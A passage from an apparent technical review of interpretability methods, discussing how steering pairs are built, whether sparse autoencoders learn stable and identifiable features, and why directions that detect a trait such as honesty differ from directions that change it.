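For the behaviours that matter most in safety work, the advantage was small or uncertain. The differences on TruthfulQA and refusal, 0.02 and 0.01, were about equal to or smaller than the variation between training runs. On Pythia, the method did worse than the public autoencoder on sycophancy. Labelled probes on Gemma reached 1.00 for sycophancy and 0.90 for refusal, so the activations contained much more information about the labels than any single unsupervised feature captured. Confounders may account for part of that information.

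TruthfulQA is also a limited test of the theory. Joshi and colleagues list it as having a single varying concept, the one its labels record. If the true and false answers in these pairs also differ in tone or length, a feature that mixes truth with tone is still scored as a success.

Most of these experiments also don't meet the proposition's requirement of as many features as varying concepts. The autoencoders had as many features as activation coordinates (2,304 for Gemma), while the word datasets had only 100 to 200 pairs. With 150 pairs, the best of 2,304 unrelated features would have a correlation of about 0.3 with a label by chance, which can't explain the high scores but makes the lower ones less impressive. In a separate test with the required number of features, MCC was 0.99 on the word datasets and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. With more features, MCC fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, but steering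 became more accurate, as measured by cosine similarity to the true activation difference, so a higher MCC doesn't guarantee a better steering vector.

To avoid using labels, the team chose the learning rate and the limit β by checking how well training runs with different random seeds agreed. Consistent results across seeds don't show whether the pairs contained the necessary changes.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs could be obtained easily by matching arbitrary texts from an existing dataset. Random matching would produce many different combinations of changes, which helps satisfy the fourth assumption. But it would enlarge V, since two arbitrary texts differ in topic, style, vocabulary and many other ways. If more than 2,304 concepts vary across the dataset, their directions in Gemma's activations can't be linearly independent, and the second assumption fails.

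### How researchers build steering pairs

Most steering pairs come from a template that changes the same things every time. In their work on representation engineering, for example, Zou and colleagues use opposite instructions about honesty. If the same true statement follows both instructions, it complies with only one of them, so compliance changes too. If the model writes its own answers, both may comply, but in one the model plays a dishonest character, probably with a different tone. Honesty never changes on its own in either case, which is consistent with the finding that probes fitted on such instructions do poorly when truth and compliance conflict.

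In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which automate the procedure. A language model writes opposing system prompts for a trait such as sycophancy, and the target model answers the same questions under both. A judge model then discards answers that don't show the requested behaviour, and the vector is the difference in means over the answers that are left. The filter removes mislabelled examples, but it also makes the instruction and the trait agree perfectly in the remaining answers. Some of the discarded answers would have helped separate the two. For example, if the model gave a candid answer despite a prompt to flatter, pairing it with a candid answer under the opposite prompt would change the instruction but not the trait.

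Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the prompt template matters. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. They built seven types of prompt from one or more of three ingredients: an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, five worked examples that show or avoid it, and a filled-in answer letter. For each type and dataset, they computed the difference in means at layer 13 from 250 pairs, then tested the vector on 500 plain questions.

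Vectors for the same behaviour, built from the same questions, had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 across prompt types. They differ partly because the activations come from positions where the model does different computations. Researchers record the activation at the answer letter if the prompt has one filled in, and otherwise at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to choose an answer. But even the three prompt types without a filled-in letter produced only moderately similar vectors, with cosines of 0.32 to 0.44. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared trait part and a part specific to its prompt type, with all these parts perpendicular and the specific parts equally long. A cosine of 0.4 would then mean that the specific part is about 1.2 times as long as the trait part.

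All seven prompt types moved the model towards the intended answer on average, and none was clearly better than the others. About a third of individual test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compared the effects question by question. The correlations between prompt types were mixed, and vectors from the five worked examples alone correlated negatively with several others. The vectors are therefore not equivalent, even though their average scores don't distinguish them.

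More pairs of the same type would not show which vector is right. Braun found that for prompts with an instruction and no filled-in letter, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs on most datasets. With a filled-in letter and no instruction, it took around 150 pairs to reach that level. The instruction vectors converge quickly because the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions.

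Steering worked better on datasets whose activation differences agreed more in direction. Braun and colleagues interpret this agreement as a sign that the model represents the behaviour along one coherent direction. But adding instructions to the prompts increased the agreement without clearly improving steering. The agreement probably rose because every pair in a dataset uses the same opposing instructions, so their effect appears in every difference. It would then partly measure how uniform the template is. These results come from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks.

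The theory is a reason to combine prompt types instead of choosing one. Suppose one type changes honesty and the wording of an instruction, while another, recorded at the same position, changes honesty and the content of the worked examples. If the changes vary enough in size, the differences from each type span a plane, and the two planes meet only along the honesty direction. This would determine the steering vector even though no pair changes honesty alone. It works only if honesty is the only change the types share. If the more honest side also sounds more careful under every type, tone and honesty always change together, and the planes meet along a mixture of the two.

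## Sparsity as a source of unique features

Sparse shift autoencoders describe the difference between two paired texts as a small number of changes. Most researchers who rely on sparsity apply it to single activations, which requires no pairs or labels. They assume that a model can represent many concepts but uses only a few at each token. If so, the right directions should describe every activation with few nonzero coefficients, and under some conditions only one set of directions can do that.

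### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

The idea is older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscientists who, in the 1990s, broke photographs down into a few basic patterns each and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. For an activation h, dictionary learning looks for a matrix D and a code z such that

h ≈ Dz, with few nonzero entries in z

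The columns of D are the atoms, each a direction of length 1. There are usually more atoms than coordinates, for example 4,096 atoms for the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160M. This gives more unknowns than equations, so an activation has infinitely many exact codes, and sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them.

Classical algorithms run a separate search for every activation, which is too slow for the billions of activations that researchers collect from language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that predicts the code directly:

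z = σ(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + b′

The function σ sets most entries to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where λ sets how heavily large coefficients count. The atoms must keep length 1, because otherwise the network could halve every coefficient and double every atom, which lowers the penalty without making the code any sparser. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of concepts that are clearly present. Many newer versions therefore drop it and simply keep the k largest entries, a rule called TopK. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150.

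### One activation with two codes

Suppose a dictionary contains an honesty direction a = (1, 0), a hedging direction b = (0, 1), and two more atoms, c = (0.8, 0.6) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4a + 1.4b and c + d. Both codes are exact and have two nonzero entries, but a monitor would report honesty and hedging under the first code and neither under the second. Knowing the dictionary perfectly therefore doesn't determine the code.

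In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that uses at most k atoms, there is another encoder that reconstructs activations to within the same error but activates different atoms on some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that autoencoders learn such dictionaries, but it does show that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes.

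The standard way to guarantee a unique sparse code is to require low coherence. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, here 0.96, between c and d. If a code has k nonzero entries and (2k − 1)μ is below 1, no other code that sparse gives the same activation. For k = 2, μ must be below 1/3. This condition is impossible to meet for realistic values of k. Any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the condition can hold only for k up to 15, but Nelson and colleagues use k = 40 with a dictionary of this size.

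The restricted isometry property asks for less. For some δ below 1, every code w with up to 2k nonzero entries must satisfy

(1 − δ)|w|² ≤ |Dw|² ≤ (1 + δ)|w|²

Suppose two codes z and z′ each have k nonzero entries and give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, the left-hand inequality implies that z = z′. The four-atom dictionary violates the property because 1.4a + 1.4b − c − d = 0 even though all four coefficients are nonzero.

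Nobody can check every combination of 2k atoms in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data, namely the atoms active for one activation together with those active for another. Any guarantee from this *approximate* property covers only the kind of data used, so it doesn't extend to detecting a kind of lie that the data didn't contain.

### Traits that always occur together

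The isometry property makes codes unique once the dictionary is known, but the autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary. To learn it, Nelson and colleagues require sufficiently rich co-occurrence. For every atom, there must be two activations whose codes have only that atom in common. For every pair of atoms, there must also be two activations, one containing each atom, whose codes share no atoms.

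Sparsity can make a feature unique because of how subspaces intersect. The atoms active in a sparse code span a subspace of activation space, and two subspaces that share only one atom intersect in a line along that atom. For example, an honest, hedged answer about medicine and an honest, blunt answer about law share only the honesty atom, so their subspaces intersect along the honesty direction.

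If honesty and hedging always occur together, every subspace spanned by co-occurring features that contains the honesty direction a also contains the hedging direction b. Intersecting these subspaces can at best identify the plane spanned by a and b, but not a itself. If the two traits vary in strength separately and coefficients can be negative, any two non-parallel directions in that plane describe the data with just as few coefficients. If their strengths are always equal, a single direction along a + b can replace both, so the sparsest description uses the mixture instead of the separate traits.

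A similar problem arises when one trait always implies another. An atom together with its coefficient is usually called a feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". An autoencoder can use one fewer nonzero coefficient by adding part of the general direction to the atom for "short" and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. Researchers call this feature absorption. If a feature for admitting mistakes absorbed honesty in this way, the general honesty feature would not activate on admissions of error, which are some of the clearest cases of honesty.

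In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for "bank" may split usefully into features for investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into features that detect only the word itself. An honesty feature might split into one for honesty about medicine and another for honesty about the model's own errors. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and so partly determines how many honesty features there are.

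### Do training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M. The autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one-to-one between the two autoencoders to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

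Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms, 30% were shared. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

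Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that high consistency is attainable. They compare two dictionaries using an adapted mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms under the best one-to-one matching. TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M scored 0.80.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues compared only decoder atoms, used half as many of them, worked on a different part of the model, and selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Their 0.80 is also an average, so it includes partial similarity between pairs that Paulo and Belrose would count as different. Similarity varied widely with how often atoms were active. Atoms active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their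 partners, while those active more than 26,700 times had 0.96.

Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than those trained with the standard penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also found the standard penalty more stable in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature had a counterpart in the other runs, with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. With the standard penalty and similar sparsity, the shares were 81% and 0.3%, but the autoencoder explained only 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. Part of the extra stability therefore comes from describing the activations less faithfully.

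More training helps only up to a point. In the same work, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched it. With 50 million, 29% did. The paper also proves that the features converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all optimal solutions have the same features, which is the point in doubt.

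### What the unstable features have in common

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to local optima, meaning that training settles on whichever decent solution is near its starting point. A better training method could fix that. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that almost never reappeared still spanned nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run, a sign of an ambiguity that better training could not remove.

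Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data built from 100 known atoms in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they placed in a single plane. They recovered the other 80 atoms in nearly every run, but the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. As in the four-atom dictionary, this happens because different pairs of atoms can describe the same point when many atoms share a plane. If features for honesty, candour and careful wording were crowded into a subspace in this way, the data would determine the subspace but not the features within it. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial data show this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in real models.

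In GPT-2, at least, removing the unstable features barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction. This held even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to surface details such as word fragments or punctuation.

Runs can also disagree with each other even when they recover the true features well. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 atoms on artificial data with 80 true features. The learned dictionaries had a match score of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other, because different runs used their spare atoms differently. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

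### Toward identifiable sparse autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues define a statistical, rather than structural, form of identifiability. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms.

They prove that it holds under four main conditions: the approximate isometry property, rich co-occurrence, enough variation in the coefficients of each set of active atoms, and a small reconstruction error. As the error goes to zero, so do the differences between runs. (When they translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they discovered that their original condition on variation was too weak, and replaced it.)

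The formal theorem applies only when the error is very small. For k = 40 and activations of length 1, the error can be at most about 0.7% of the activation's length, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. In the experiments on Pythia-160M, the most accurate autoencoder had a typical error of about 38%. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about these networks, although it suggests what to improve.

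Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK autoencoder in three cumulative steps:

- **AbsTopK** keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value, so that one atom can represent both a concept and its opposite. An ordinary TopK autoencoder often needs two nearly opposite atoms for this.
- **iSAE** adds a penalty on overlap between the 2k atoms that compete most strongly for an activation.
- **iSAE-ME** also lets the encoder refine its code over five steps instead of predicting it in one.

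They trained each version several times, both on artificial data with 4,096 known atoms and on activations from Pythia-160M. To compare codes, they divided the number of atoms active in both runs by the number active in either, a ratio labelled "overlap of codes" in the table.

| Version | Overlap of codes, artificial data | Overlap of codes, Pythia | Cosine of matched atoms, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
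|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On Pythia, two TopK runs had fairly similar dictionaries, but their overlap of 0.398 means they shared only about 23 of the 40 active atoms. AbsTopK raised this to about 31. Adding the penalty then lowered it to 28, and adding the five-step encoder lowered it to 22, slightly below the TopK result. AbsTopK alone was therefore the most stable version, even though the theory recommends the penalty.

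As intended, the penalty reduced the typical cosine between competing atoms, from about 0.048 to 0.038, close to the 0.036 expected of random directions. When Nelson and colleagues computed the codes with a classical search algorithm instead of the encoder, the penalty raised their overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, but the trained encoder did not benefit from the better dictionary. On DINOv2, an image model, the encoder did benefit, and iSAE had the most stable codes, with an overlap of 0.585 against 0.519 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training difficulties explain most of the remaining instability.

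The artificial data also exaggerate the gain from AbsTopK. The true coefficients in these data are both positive and negative, and TopK couldn't represent both signs because it had only as many atoms as there were concepts.

Greater stability didn't make confounders easier to remove. In one test, the team deleted features to remove a spurious correlation from a separate probe. Plain TopK scored highest, at 0.381, while the modified versions scored between 0.293 and 0.348. Nelson and colleagues point out that the test may favour TopK, because a coefficient of zero clearly means "absent" only when coefficients can't be negative.

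### Theorems about recovering the true features

Other theorems concern correctness. Song and colleagues use a result from dictionary learning. If no two codes with at most k nonzero entries give the same activation, then there is a finite set of such codes whose activations determine the dictionary up to order and scale. This set has k·C(K, k)² codes, where K is the number of atoms and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. That is 940,800 codes for 16 atoms and k = 3, and more than 10¹⁹⁰ for 4,096 atoms and k = 40, which is too many for any real dataset. Much less data may be enough in practice. With 16 atoms, Song and colleagues recovered the dictionary with a score of 0.97 from 50,000 examples.

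*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the reconstruction objective of an autoencoder. It assumes that concepts are active independently of one another, all with the same probability, and that no two concept directions have a positive dot product. As that probability approaches zero, one of the optimal solutions recovers every concept exactly. The researcher doesn't need to know how many concepts there are, because any spare atoms can be zero. But the paper's proof that this optimum is unique covers only the case with exactly as many atoms as concepts.

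One of their examples shows how the autoencoder can return the wrong strengths when concepts are less sparse. Three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their strengths in some text are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. If only one of the three had been active, the autoencoder would have returned the correct strengths.

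Real activations are far from these premises. The theorem describes an extreme case in which almost no activation contains more than one concept, whereas researchers let dozens of atoms be active at once. In a space of d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive dot products with one another. That allows 1,536 concepts in Pythia-160M, fewer than the atoms in any of the dictionaries trained on it here. Honesty and hedging are also not independent if honest answers contain hedges more often than dishonest ones.

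*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training algorithm finds all the true features under the conditions of its data model. The proof covers training itself and not just the best solution, so it bears on the worry about local optima. The data model has more features than dimensions, and each activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative coefficients. The algorithm adjusts each unit's bias, the constant added before σ, so that the unit is active on a suitably small share of the data. A practical variant, tested on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned more consistent features than TopK.

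Chen and colleagues justify non-negative coefficients by saying that the opposite of a feature is often a quite different concept, but Nelson and colleagues improved stability by dropping that restriction. If lying is just negative honesty, one atom with positive and negative coefficients should cover both, but lying needs a separate atom if it involves something of its own, such as keeping track of what the listener believes. The researcher decides whether to allow negative coefficients before training starts, so optimizing the objective doesn't determine which account is right.

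Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because the concepts themselves are correlated. They describe one way to avoid it, by fine-tuning the language model together with the autoencoder while forcing the atoms to be nearly orthogonal. Each activation then has a unique code, but these are activations of the fine-tuned model, not the original.

### Is honesty one of the features?

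Even if all these difficulties were solved and every run returned the same 4,096 atoms, researchers would still have to find out which of them, if any, represented honesty. They could not use the original honesty data to tell an atom for honesty from one for hedging. But with a fixed list of atoms, a few blunt honest answers would be enough to choose between the two, whereas without sparsity the candidates include every mixture of a and b.

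Automatic descriptions of features can't show whether the features are stable across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Descriptions written by a language model could still accurately predict when the features would be active, though few of the features reappeared in other runs. Checking for stability therefore catches a failure that is easy to miss when the descriptions are plausible. It doesn't catch a mixture such as a + b if every run returns it.

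Honesty may not be one of the autoencoder's features, because a broad trait need not be sparse. In the GPT-2 experiments, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, whereas an assistant might be honest at nearly every token. If honesty never varied in the training data, the autoencoder could store it in the constant b′, and no atom would represent it. If honesty were present in half of all answers, an honesty atom would be one of the k active atoms at about half of all positions. The autoencoder could free that place by adding a little of the honesty direction to many atoms for particular kinds of honest answer. That would fit two earlier findings about other concepts. Mueller and colleagues usually needed several autoencoder features to predict one concept well, and no single unsupervised feature matched a labelled probe for sycophancy.

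Barez and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for exploring what a model represents, and methods that use labelled data when the concept is known in advance. Following their advice, someone who finds a candidate honesty feature would intervene on it to test whether removing it makes the model less honest, whether activating it alone makes the model more honest, and whether anything else changes.

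## Directions for detecting a trait and directions for changing it

Someone who tests a candidate honesty feature by steering with it assumes that the same direction detects honesty and changes it. Usually the two directions differ, even when the data identify the trait completely. A detector's score must not depend on other traits, while a steering vector must leave other traits unchanged.

### Two directions for one trait

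Suppose again that h = z·a + s·b + noise, where honesty z and tone s are independent and each is equally often +1 or −1. This time a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Because the traits are independent, the difference in means is 2a, so the data identify the honesty direction up to scale.

However, using a as a detector gives the score z + 0.6s, which depends partly on tone. When the noise is small, the best linear detector is w = (0.8, −0.6). It is perpendicular to b, so its score is 0.8z whatever the tone. The angle between w and a is 37 degrees.

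To see what w does as a steering vector, write it as a combination of the two trait directions:

w = 1.25a − 0.75b

If later layers extract z and s as the formula defines them, adding w raises honesty by 1.25 units and lowers tone by 0.75, so the answers become more honest but also blunter.

| Vector | Score for an activation | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | z + 0.6s | Honesty +1, tone unchanged |
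| w = (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8z | Honesty +1.25, tone −0.75 |

A perfect steering vector can also be a poor detector. Suppose tone affects the activations three times as strongly, so that b = (1.8, 2.4). Adding the vector a still changes only honesty. But honest blunt answers now score −0.8 along a, while dishonest hedged ones score 0.8. The AUROC over all answers is therefore only 0.75 along a, although the detector w still separates honest from dishonest answers perfectly.

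The two directions coincide when a and b are perpendicular, but whether a and b are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. If an invertible matrix A relates two equivalent models, a steering vector v in one becomes Av in the other, and a detector w becomes A⁻ᵀw. The dot product w·v stays the same, but the angle between the two vectors can change. Park and colleagues proposed an inner product under which separable concepts are orthogonal, and using it would make the two directions coincide in this example.

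### Classifier weights and activation patterns

Researchers who study brain recordings met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who trusted a classifier's weights might cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first, although it records none of the brain signal.

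They call such weights a *filter*, and the vector that describes where the signal appears, here (1, 0), an *activation pattern*. For a single filter w, the corresponding pattern is

p = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. This is the covariance of each coordinate with the filter's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the honesty example with negligible noise, Σw is 0.8a and the variance is 0.64, so p = 1.25a. The formula turns the detector back into the honesty direction. In general, the pattern of the best linear classifier for two groups with the same covariance is proportional to their difference in means.

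Haufe and colleagues point out that the quality of a pattern depends on the quality of the filter it comes from. In the original honesty data, where honest answers always hedge, the formula turns almost any detector into the mixture a + b. When the correlation is weaker, the conversion can even move the direction further from a. In the earlier example with perpendicular traits and a correlation of 0.8, the best probe was 18 degrees from a, but its pattern, the difference in means, was 39 degrees away. The formula removes the influence of traits that vary independently of honesty, but removing a correlated trait still requires a label for that trait.

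Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to image networks. They added features to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and took the resulting change in the activations as the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network and three datasets, classifier weights were better at separating pictures with the feature from those without it, but patterns were closer to the true direction. The patterns' closer match is partly a consequence of the test, since averaging such changes gives a difference in means. The classifier weights also changed direction when the team rescaled the coordinates.

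Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn a pair of directions for each visual concept (*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*). The decoding direction shows where in a picture the concept is present, and the encoding direction shows how the network's prediction responds when the concept changes. Both are needed to estimate how much a concept in one part of a picture contributed to the prediction.

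### Truthfulness and sentiment in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the distinction on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a series of directions that runs from a detector to the difference in means Δμ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Σ_W is the average covariance within the two groups. Raising λ has the same effect as adding equal noise in every direction. In the honesty example, a λ close to zero gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), and a very large λ gives the direction a.

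For a fair comparison of steering, the vectors were scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did.

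The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and some directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering, the intermediate directions' advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The gap between the best detector and the best steering vector was more robust, appearing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

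Sadeghi and Becker were able to predict which directions would steer best by assuming that only the part of a vector along Δμ changes behaviour. Under that assumption, adding w in the honesty example would raise honesty by 0.8 instead of 1.25. The activation data are the same in both cases, but the later layers respond differently. The strongest steering vector therefore depends on how the later layers respond, which a probe's training data don't include.

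Probes also transferred between models better than steering vectors did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text, then used them to transfer probes and steering vectors, with a different rule for each. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones.

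### Detecting invented places and refusing to describe them

A detector can also fail at steering because it tracks a different variable from the one the researcher wants to change. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe and the difference in means both separated real from invented perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The labels recorded whether the thing existed, not whether the model refused, so there was no particular reason to expect the vector to produce refusals.

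The team also built a detection direction and a refusal direction from a model's token vectors, and found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between them in four models. They regard this small positive cosine as a robust sign of the gap between detection and control, although they found that it doesn't predict whether steering works. Much of it may come from words that appear in both directions' word lists. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", while one favours "It" and the other disfavours it. If all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these three shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

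They also found two detection directions that each separated real from invented things almost perfectly, but had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with each other. So there was no single detection direction to compare with the refusal direction.

Rotating one detection direction by 15 degrees towards refusal gave a vector that raised refusals of subtly false questions from 13% to 60%. But in a preliminary test on 20 invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate of 80% to 90%, so it isn't clear that the rotation made a difference.

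### Four known concepts

Real prompts rarely have labels for every trait that a steering vector might affect. Mueller and colleagues instead used sentences generated from a grammar, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. To create a confounder, they oversampled positive sentences among those about science. They then scored every method on 1,007 separate sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, so the correlation could not raise the scores.

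Linear probes identified the concepts best at correlations up to 0.9, and autoencoders did considerably worse. Among the autoencoders, the sparse shift and TopK types generally did best. Autoencoders trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences. Correlating the past tense with the passive voice instead gave similar results.

The autoencoders' features had high disentanglement, but their completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. They also scored high on *informativeness*, which measures whether a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features together, and *explicitness*, which measures whether a simple classifier is enough. From these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering with a feature might not change its own concept enough but should leave other concepts unchanged.

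### Steering one concept changes others

To test this, they took the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept value, such as "science" or "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every value changed. *Selectivity*, as defined earlier, is the ratio of a feature's intended effect to its summed side effects on other concepts. *Independence* is the ratio of the same intended effect to the summed effects that other concepts' features have on the feature's target value. The table gives averages.

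| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

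These measures are strict because each sum covers seven to nine other values. A selectivity of 0.84 means the average side effect is about 15% of the intended effect, while 0.25 means it is about half. A few individual features had higher selectivity, up to 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently make the scores worse. For TopK, selectivity fell on Pythia but rose on Gemma, so the confounder in the data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

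Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. This shows only that the features' effects don't interact, which isn't enough to show that the features are independent. Effects also add in the honesty example. The best detector for tone is (0, 1), and adding it raises tone by 1.25 and lowers honesty by 0.75. Adding the honesty and tone detectors together raises each trait by 0.5, the sum of their separate effects, even though each detector changes both traits.

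An autoencoder can avoid this mistake because each feature has one set of weights for detection and a separate atom that steering adds to the activation. The experiment shows that this separation isn't enough to prevent side effects, at least when a feature is set to five times its usual maximum. Steering that strongly probably produces activations unlike any the last-layer probes were trained on, so some of the measured side effects may not appear in the text. The few published steered texts generally changed as intended.

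### A flat score at a correlation of 1

Mueller and colleagues caution that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. In their results, however, the MCC of sparse shift autoencoders stayed roughly constant as the correlation between concepts rose to 1.0, which seems to conflict with that caveat. They attribute this stability to the theory behind the method.

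The way they built the data mostly explains this. At a setting of 1.0, every sentence about science is positive, but sentences about other subjects are still positive, neutral or negative equally often. If a quarter of the sentences are about science, the ordinary correlation between "science" and "positive" is only about 0.58, and it can't exceed 0.82 whatever the share. The data also contain the pairs that the method needs. In about 3% of random pairs, the only change is between science and another subject, and in about another 3%, only the sentiment changes. In the original honesty data, by contrast, neither trait ever changes alone.

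A flat score also doesn't prove that the method separated the concepts. A feature that adds two uncorrelated traits with equal variance still has a correlation of 0.71 with each. And the MCC averages over all four concepts, including voice and tense, which were not among the correlated concepts.

The steering scores cover correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 but not 1.0. However, Mueller and colleagues report that autoencoders trained at 1.0 tended to change several concepts at once. For example, steering with a science feature trained without the correlation made Gemma begin a story about a girl with a genetic disorder. With the version trained at 1.0, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave". The published examples come from standard and TopK autoencoders, so it is unclear whether sparse shift features would change fewer concepts at once.

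### Input features and output features

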